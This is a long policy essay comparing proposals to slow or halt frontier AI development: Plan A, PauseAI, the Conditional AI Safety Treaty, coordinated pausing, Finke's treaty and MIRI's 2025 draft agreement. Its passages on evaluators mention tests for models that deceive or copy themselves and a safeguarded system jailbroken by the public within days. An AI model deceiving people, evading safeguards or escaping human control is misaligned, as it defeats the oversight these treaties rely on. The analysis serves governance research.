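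The plan also sets a calendar limit, but on factories instead of training runs. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth in the production of robots and compute, with tradable permits for companies. In 2032 the American share would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Rodriguez and Cox give the limit as one doubling a year. The two limits may apply to different periods, since Forethought cites about fivefold annual growth in the stock of compute until 2033 and at most a doubling each year after that.

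Plan A therefore combines a timetable for hardware with less precise safety judgements about AI capabilities. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would ban a training practice when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, so every country could see the evidence, but the strongest countries, which have the most to gain from the next step, would still decide how to interpret it.

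*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives two reasons for letting compute grow in a plan meant to slow AI down. Inspectors can watch and guard data centres, whereas new algorithms leak to secret projects. Spare compute also lets developers accept the "safety tax" of using safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could use only models that reason in readable text, and add chips to make up for the gains lost by avoiding faster but unreadable methods.

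The plan's drawback is that it deliberately creates an overhang of chips. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year could take less than a day. A defector could also start using banned algorithms at once, which would speed it up further.

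More compute also makes cheating more valuable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimate from the author's colleague that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. By 2033, that share would equal half the compute the whole world had when the deal began. The author acknowledges that the percentage inspectors can safely miss shrinks as the total grows.

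If the agreement breaks down, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could shut down and destroy its data centres, leaving both with an agreed smaller reserve.

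Forethought doubts that a country would destroy its rival's data centres in response to a breach. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. To stop the US from soon rebuilding, China would also have to bomb chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s would make up much of the physical economy. Even a few days' delay might be too long. Nuclear deterrence works because nobody wants to strike first, but here that reluctance would protect the country that cheated.

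Forethought therefore leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories, and letting ability increase slowly through software. If this proved unsafe, governments could still build more hardware, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy hardware that had become valuable. A commenter on *AI 2040* who had worked on the project preferred a similar version, and guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. As Barnett described, the weakness of this route is that cheats need ever smaller clusters as algorithms improve, whereas satellites can at least see the buildings that hold an overhang of chips.

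*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% under a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures are personal guesses that compare a careful version of one plan with a crude version of the other. The paper also cites a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or badly degrades within ten years, so the 95% must assume that the deal holds.

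### The argument over exits

Both sides of the November 2025 debate wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Supporters of Plan A complained that MIRI's draft has no exit plan, since it stops most development, including work on stronger models that could help with safety research. Defenders of the halt replied that the draft creates an international body that can change the rules once developers have credible evidence of safety. They thought a more detailed exit plan written now would be guesswork and should be left to people who know more. A supporter of Plan A answered that once the body started approving development, the world would be following Plan A.

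That answer is a large concession, because if both plans end in the same approval process, they differ mainly in when it starts and how capable AI is by then. Plan A starts it at once and requires many judgements in a row, any of which could be a fatal mistake if the models are close to dangerous. A halt postpones the judgements, but safety researchers would have to work with weaker models in the meantime. *Five counterintuitive insights* warns that their findings might not apply to later designs, just as safety work done before the transformer would have been largely wasted.

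The strongest argument for Plan A is that treaties do not last. If a slowdown has a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the risk stays constant, a thirty-year halt has only a one in eight chance of surviving. If Plan A failed after five years, researchers would at least have had five years of work with better models than a halt would allow. But there would also be far more chips than after a halt that restricted them, and the race would resume with more capable models. Whether the extra research is worth the extra speed depends on how hard alignment is. Supporters of a halt generally think that models able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust with it.

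## Pauses that last until conditions are met

Whether governments halt AI development or only slow it, someone eventually has to decide if more capable AI is safe to build. Two Dutch groups have written proposals that depend on that decision. PauseAI wants to halt development now, until developers can show that larger models are safe. The Existential Risk Observatory would let development continue under supervision and stop it when public evaluators find the risk unacceptable. The groups' leaders, Meindertsma and Barten, called for a pause together in a 2023 article, and their later proposals differ mostly in their view of what governments would accept.

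The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. In that case, PauseAI's plan would keep the ban in place, while the Observatory's would probably allow training to continue.

### PauseAI's halt

PauseAI (2024) calls for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty signed by all UN member states. Companies could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if the systems' safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

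PauseAI's proposal has no schedule for lowering its compute threshold. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the ability condition instead covers smaller models that better methods have made dangerous. This means no conference has to vote on a new threshold, but officials have to predict a model's ability before the training run starts.

The parameter condition adds less. Developers have often used about twenty tokens (fragments of words) of training text per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 10^12 parameters takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, twelve times the compute threshold. The condition would matter mainly for models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

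In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) changed its ability condition from a comparison with GPT-4 to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold stayed the same but became easier to check. Only this condition would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, released about two weeks earlier. Its 671 billion parameters and its training compute are under the other two limits, but its developers reported an MMLU score of about 91%. A developer could probably get around the condition by leaving exam-style material out of the training data, and end up with a model that is poor at MMLU but very good at programming.

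The agency would also have to approve much smaller training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, which is fewer than the 1.5 billion in the largest version of GPT-2. The agency would have to make a great many of these decisions, and PauseAI gives no criteria for them.

PauseAI would let large training runs resume only once their safety "can be guaranteed". Nobody knows how to guarantee this today. PauseAI writes that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". The 2025 version of its proposal calls the pause "temporary", but it could well be permanent. PauseAI would still approve larger runs if people could assure their safety, partly because researchers would learn from them. If that never became possible, it suggests trying to raise human intelligence with other technologies.

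Safety alone would not end the halt, because PauseAI also demands democratic control. Under the version PauseAI (2026) published in April, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system over objections to its instructions or built-in values. The required size of the coalition would matter as much as any technical test. If a handful of states could block every deployment, the pause might never end. If a veto required half the world, a bloc not led by a great power would rarely use it.

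In 2024, PauseAI looked to the AI safety summits for a treaty. By 2025 it had concluded that the summits had produced nothing binding, and it asked for a faster process that no single country could veto. But it also calls the involvement of the United States and China crucial. If either refused to join, the treaty would miss a large share of frontier training, so each has a veto in practice.

PauseAI expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less. To delay this, it suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing the improvement of chips. Both measures would slow the growth of effective compute. They would also affect much more than AI companies, since faster chips are also used in products such as phones and in weather forecasting.

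PauseAI has campaigned mainly through protests. The first, in May 2023, was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Members later gathered at the Bletchley summit and at OpenAI's headquarters, and on 13 May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit. Meindertsma called the Bletchley Declaration a small first step and wanted binding treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol and the ban on blinding laser weapons as precedents. PauseAI points to polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. The organisation is fragile. A commenter on its Effective Altruism Forum fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked how it was telling local organisers that it had money only until October.

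### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten proposed the Observatory's treaty in TIME in November 2024. He wrote that many people find an immediate pause politically unpalatable, since human-level AI may be far off and present systems do a lot of good. But he thought another breakthrough like the transformer might bring such AI within a few months of training, so he wanted the rules in place beforehand. He borrowed the idea of "if-then commitments" from a paper in Science by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Governments or companies make these commitments in advance and act on them if AI systems show specified dangerous abilities.

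Barten's treaty would require its signatories, including at least the United States and China, to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes that several governments had set up to test models would decide when AI had reached that point.

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, proposed provisions to implement the idea. The institutes would set a compute threshold, decide what counts towards it and revise it as needed. Public evaluators with access to a model's inner workings would audit models above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The rules would apply to every developer,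 including any international laboratory.

The treaty doesn't specify a FLOP threshold. Getting the number right matters less than it would for a cap, because the threshold is only a first filter for deciding which models to audit. The dangerous mistake would be to set it so high that some important models go unaudited.

Its burden of proof is less clear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer who fails to convince them has to stop. But governments have to enforce a pause only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. The recommendations don't cover what happens if an audit proves neither safety nor danger, which seems the most likely result. The institutes may demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set limit, but they don't have to.

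Barten's article proposes a stricter condition, under which laboratories could develop more general AI if they demonstrated that the risk of losing control was less than, "say, 0.002% per year". He describes this as the threshold accepted for nuclear reactors. The paper instead cites the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. That figure is five times higher than Barten's, and it applies to an accident far less serious than human extinction.

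Demonstrating either figure would be the hard part. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have nothing comparable. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.002%, developers would need about 150,000 years of running such models without a loss of control, added up over all copies. They would have to support the figure with arguments instead. The risk also adds up across models. If 200 models each carried an independent risk of exactly 0.002% a year, the total risk would be 0.4% a year, or about 4% over a decade.

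Informed guesses about the real risk can be far higher. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses for an economic model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% during a full-speed takeoff and still about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If those guesses are roughly right, a limit of 0.002% would stop all frontier development as AI neared expert level, and Barten's treaty would then work much like PauseAI's.

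On LessWrong, a reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". This is a good objection because progress may speed up near the brink. In Gan's scenario, AI takes eighteen months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists, and half of that progress happens in the last three months. Auditors who came every three months could miss that entire half. Gan's figures are assumptions, not forecasts, but they are a reason to tie audits to compute used or to gains in ability instead of to the calendar.

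The same reader asked how countries would check on one another. The 2025 paper proposes customs and sales records, remote monitoring of data centres, inspections and, if further research succeeds, chips that report on their own use. Another reader objected to Barten's hope that people close to Donald Trump would support the treaty, arguing that Trump and his daughter Ivanka had taken their view of AI from people who want the United States to build human-level AI before China does. Barten didn't dispute this, but replied that understanding how powerful AI might become is often a first step towards worrying about it.

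The London Futurists podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* also discusses verification, focusing on the temptation to cheat where cheating is hard to detect. A commenter on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* was more worried about whether states would sign. The commenter argued that leading states rarely give up an advantage, as climate talks have shown, and thought the United States was less willing to bind itself at the Paris summit in February 2025 than it had been at Seoul.

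### A pause agreed among developers

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a conditional pause that companies would coordinate themselves. The results of tests for dangerous abilities would determine whether a developer may continue with a model or release it. Such schemes test whether a model can, for example, carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, acquire weapons or copy itself to other computers.

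A scheme among developers could start much sooner than a treaty because only a few companies train the largest models. But those companies have the most to lose from a bad test result, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers are concerned about the conflict of interest when developers test their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, which shows that companies will sometimes stop, but each company made its own decision. The companies in a scheme also could not make a competitor outside it comply.

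### Whether evaluators can tell

The two later stages of Barten's treaty, the audit and the pause, assume that evaluators can recognise an unacceptable risk. Britain's AI Security Institute is the most obvious candidate, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. Yet the institute acknowledged in 2024 that tests cannot certify a system as safe, because the science was "too nascent". Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* adds that staff never endorse the safety of a particular model, but that tests give governments evidence for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

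On this account, tests can justify starting a pause but not ending one. That is enough for Barten's idea of a halt when evaluators find danger, but not for the requirement that the institutes be convinced that a model is safe, since the best-equipped institute declines to call any model safe.

Starting a pause is also difficult because, as Righetti points out, a model can pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. He proposes first deciding what evidence would persuade a government to stop development, then designing a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial could settle an argument about misuse, but it would take months, during which developers might release a better model, and nobody would want to run a comparable trial for loss of control.

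A reassuring test result may not hold up outside the laboratory, so an institute that relies on one could misjudge an AI system's safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which well-rewarded testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to produce harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people found one within five days.

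The alternative is to make developers supply affirmative evidence of safety, as Miotti and Wasil proposed. Scholefield and colleagues describe later work that lists possible kinds of evidence, including evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, but the research is at an early stage. They also cite Marie Buhl and others, who expect the first safety cases to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and later ones to rely on mathematical models or proofs. The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, have published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities.

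A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, but that argument stops working once the model gains the ability. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. The developer of a model with dangerous abilities would have to argue instead that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't misbehave, and nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

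A dangerous model can pass tests for dangerous abilities if the testers overlook something, while a requirement for affirmative evidence of safety stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. Affirmative evidence is the better standard if a mistake could be irreversible. But for now requiring it amounts to a ban, as it would under Miotti and Wasil's plan, so a government that adopts this standard should plan for a halt. A conditional treaty that relies on tests is easier to sign, but it might not stop anything until a model has done serious harm or a test has produced an unmistakable result.

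### The institutes since 2024

Barten chose the institutes partly because they are public and so independent of the mostly private laboratories. But governments can change the institutes' priorities. In February 2025 the British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and shifted its focus to threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. That June the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it, among other things, to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That task would make it an odd choice to enforce a treaty that halts American training runs.

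According to the government, the British institute's first report on trends in frontier AI shows what systems can do in controlled tests and does not assess real-world risks. A treaty would need an assessment of those risks. In May 2026 the institute published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and agreed to share research and best practice in evaluation with its Australian counterpart. Such cooperation is a small start on the network that Scholefield and colleagues had in mind.

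China's place in the network was uncertain from the beginning. Barten's article counts China among the countries that had set up an institute. Four months later, the paper reported that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. The paper also notes that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so American and Chinese evaluators, for example, would have to accept each other's findings. PauseAI's international agency would avoid this problem if states let foreign inspectors examine their most valuable software.

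### Ending the pause

Finke starts from a limit on training compute like the one in MIRI's draft and asks how governments would agree to relax it. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements Finke compares sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore have no model among these agreements for the part that matters most to countries hoping to end a pause.

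Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to members, and whether they have precedents. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't indicate whether AI is safe. Progress in safety research tracks the risk much better, though experts may disagree over whether there has been enough. A council of experts could decide, but its members might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed them.

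People would also try to manipulate whatever condition the treaty set. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the condition's wording regardless of its purpose. If the treaty ended the limit after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

Finke recommends that governments limit compute for five years and meanwhile set up an organisation to propose the conditions for lifting the limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could also withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

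The agreement expires unless its members act, which gives a lot of power to any government that wants the limit to end. Such a government can refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke mentions letting a subset of the members decide, which would help if the subset did not have to include the most reluctant party. A rule that kept the limit in force during a deadlock would be safer, but states that doubt the danger would be less willing to sign.

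| Proposal | When the limit applies | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | From the start | International agency, with a veto over deployment for a coalition of states | Training stays banned |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Once evaluators find unacceptable risk | Network of AI safety institutes | The text leaves this open |
| Finke | From the start, for five years | New organisation proposes conditions and the parties agree | The limit ends unless the parties extend it |

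All of these arrangements get harder to sustain the longer they last, because the countries have to keep complying while the experts decide. In Gan's model, the United States and China (a leader and a follower six months behind) pause together, but their stock of compute doubles every six months. The more compute a country has, the faster it could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years.

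Each country can discourage cheating by monitoring more closely, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, which is still little more than half of Finke's five years, and doubling the cost means the agreement is never worth making. These numbers depend on assumed national payoffs and are not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. It gives governments a second reason, besides the compute overhang, to limit the number of chips during a pause, because the growth of compute limits how long the agreement lasts in the model.

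## MIRI's 2025 agreement to halt the advance towards superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement would limit chips and research as well as training runs. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the institute's Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025. It is an example of what governments could sign if they decided to postpone superintelligence until people could build it safely. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and think no government should accept that risk. They compare it with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

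MIRI's agreement begins with the United States and China because neither could sustain a halt alone. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore lead a coalition that persuades other countries to join and keeps AI chips from those that refuse.

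An earlier version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. MIRI wrote it partly because members of the US House and Senate had asked which laws would help. Scher presented the treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* before the book came out, and warned that its content might change. The November version kept the same compute limits but moved most of the power from an international agency to the US and Chinese governments.

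### What the draft bans and allows

Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is mainly meant to restrict what people can do with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but they could stop people from improving them much. Existing models would stay legal, unlike under a literal reading of Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

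The draft counts either the operations a developer performs or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore couldn't lower its total by calculating in 8-bit numbers, as it might under Miotti and Wasil's definition. But the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could take a published model and post-train it ten times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Inspectors would see those runs and could refuse them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so inspectors would not see a long series of them.

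For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, all the training code, an estimate of the total compute, and supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to consent in writing before the run began. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. These rules would apply in every member state, so a Brazilian university would need signatures from American and Chinese officials to train a model with a few times GPT-2's compute.

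The technical body could also grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, including for runs above the ban.

### Who can change the limits

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. It appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, and either country can veto what the technical body does.

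The draft has no timetable for lowering the thresholds. The technical body can change them, subject to the veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. If the technical body learned of a much more efficient training method and lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23 FLOP, either government could restore the old limit a month later. The government whose companies were ready to use the method would have the strongest reason to do so. A deadlock would leave the limits unchanged, as it would under Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

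The book's version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency. A majority of its fifteen-member council could keep an emergency change in force, so the United States could lose a vote on lowering the cap. Under *Article IV*, which contains the training rules in the same version, an application would count as approved if the agency did not reply or ask for more time within 30 days.

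| | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, ten elected | United States and China at first |
| Changing the thresholds | Majority vote | Either country can veto |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | International agency, with silence counting as consent | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
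| Exemptions | Two-thirds of the council | Director-general, subject to veto |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Majority vote | Consensus |

A member of MIRI's team explained in a forum discussion that the new version relies on the two countries' existing intelligence services instead of a centralised authority. That is more realistic, since neither country would be likely to let thirteen others outvote it on a matter it considered vital. The drawback is that a limit meant to keep pace with the technology can change only when both governments agree.

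Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body could judge when the limits should change by testing legally trained models to see how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods, so these tests would mostly measure progress the body already knew about and would reveal little about methods kept secret.

### Why the draft restricts research

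Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include it because, as Barnett argues, the size of the clusters that inspectors have to watch falls as fast as methods improve.

Under the draft, inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s. If efficiency tripled each year, a single H100 could do the work of those sixteen, as measured at the start, after about two and a half years. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary computer would reach the same level one to two years later. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would consider wrong even if it were.

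MIRI also worries about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. By one estimate it cites, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. An approach to AI unrelated to today's neural networks might also need far fewer chips.

Article VIII would therefore restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which of the restricted research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research.

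The hard part would be deciding what belongs in each group, because a discovery such as a cheaper way to train a medical model may also help people train general-purpose models. One forum commenter summarised the article as a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level AI and then bans it. A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

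Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because few people have the skills to break it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Chinese officials could interview American researchers, with American officials sitting in to prevent misconduct. To discourage cheating, governments could offer these researchers other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

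As a legal precedent, MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even privately. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. The precedent is also weaker for AI, because companies and universities developed most of the methods and have already published many of them.

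If a partly effective ban slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, one H100 would match the original sixteen after about seven years instead of two and a half. To delay that for thirty years, the ban would have to hold the yearly gain below about 10%.

### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have to move every group of chips above the sixteen-chip threshold into declared data centres. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were if they admitted inspectors. Each country would give the technical body a register of its chips, update it every 90 days and report any transfer two weeks in advance. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

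Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. The book calls eight chips clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to drop to eight. They chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are very hard to find.

Sixteen chips are also too slow to break the ban quickly. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and works at half its capacity, together they take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, and about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast. The table gives their figures for clusters of other sizes and the date by which they expect officials to have registered each.

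| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Officials would register clusters of between sixteen and 10,000 chips, starting with the largest, at about the time each could first finish a forbidden training run. Larger sites are an exception because they could finish one within hours, but they are also the easiest to find. This schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every group of chips above the threshold. Negotiators would need either a longer deadline or a much faster search.

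Finding the chips would start with sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Inspectors would visit sites that use unusual amounts of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Officials could interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think that 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, that 1,000 may or may not be, and that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

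New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The council could also limit yearly production. This would slow the growth in compute, and in Gan's model slower growth lets a pause last longer.

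Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether the chips are running a finished model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training but still let the chips answer users' questions. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the work that operators had declared. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually report on their own use, but they expect this to take another two to five years.

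Slow cables may work less well against reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at a problem, which could look like ordinary use.

### Catching and stopping a violation

If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than twenty inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. That rule would suit this agreement better, provided a country could not block an inspection of itself.

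Under the draft, the two leading countries would have to rely on spying and whistleblowers. The draft strongly protects whistleblowers, promising asylum to them and their families and voiding any contract that forbids them to speak. A researcher might also report a secret project out of fear of superintelligence. Fear of the technology was less often a motive in nuclear weapons programmes.

Under Article XII, if sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member could use cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes to stop a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country outside the agreement. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would end the attack, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The article puts much of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal into legal form and adds rules against abuse. Precedents for such attacks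 include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. As with Osirak, the country attacked had no nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would be much harder to keep after a strike on China or the United States.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, after which a country that wanted to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its industry. They chose to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI, and they accept that this leaves less time to react to a violation. At the speeds in their table, a country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's estimated total, in about four months.

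A country that wanted to leave the agreement lawfully would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft makes leaving this difficult because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

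### Reaching the agreement and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole text at once. Appendix C describes six stages, which they present as one possible path and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each country starts tracking its own chips.
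2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. The two countries confidentially report their most important AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, and other countries begin to join.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.
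6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it has learned.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. A country that knew when its rival was starting a large training run would be less likely to mistake it for something worse, and both countries would gain experience with inspections before having to rely on them. But the limits start only at the fourth stage, so companies could keep training larger models during the first three. If those stages took five years, the agreement would have to contain much more capable models than it was written for.

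The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some in the accompanying paper. Alignment researchers would need a track record, built over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve, and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Development would restart in a project that the whole world could monitor. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the balance of power.

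None of this would be legally binding. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the council agrees on them, and other members can only make recommendations. If the council still consisted of the United States and China, those two governments could end the halt worldwide without meeting any of the conditions. PauseAI's plan would give a coalition of other countries a veto over the deployment of superhuman AI. A similar veto in MIRI's agreement would protect countries that had agreed to stop but had no seat on the council.

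### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues most readily concede the objection that governments don't want such an agreement. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments can take the less demanding steps first. MIRI's summary adds that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

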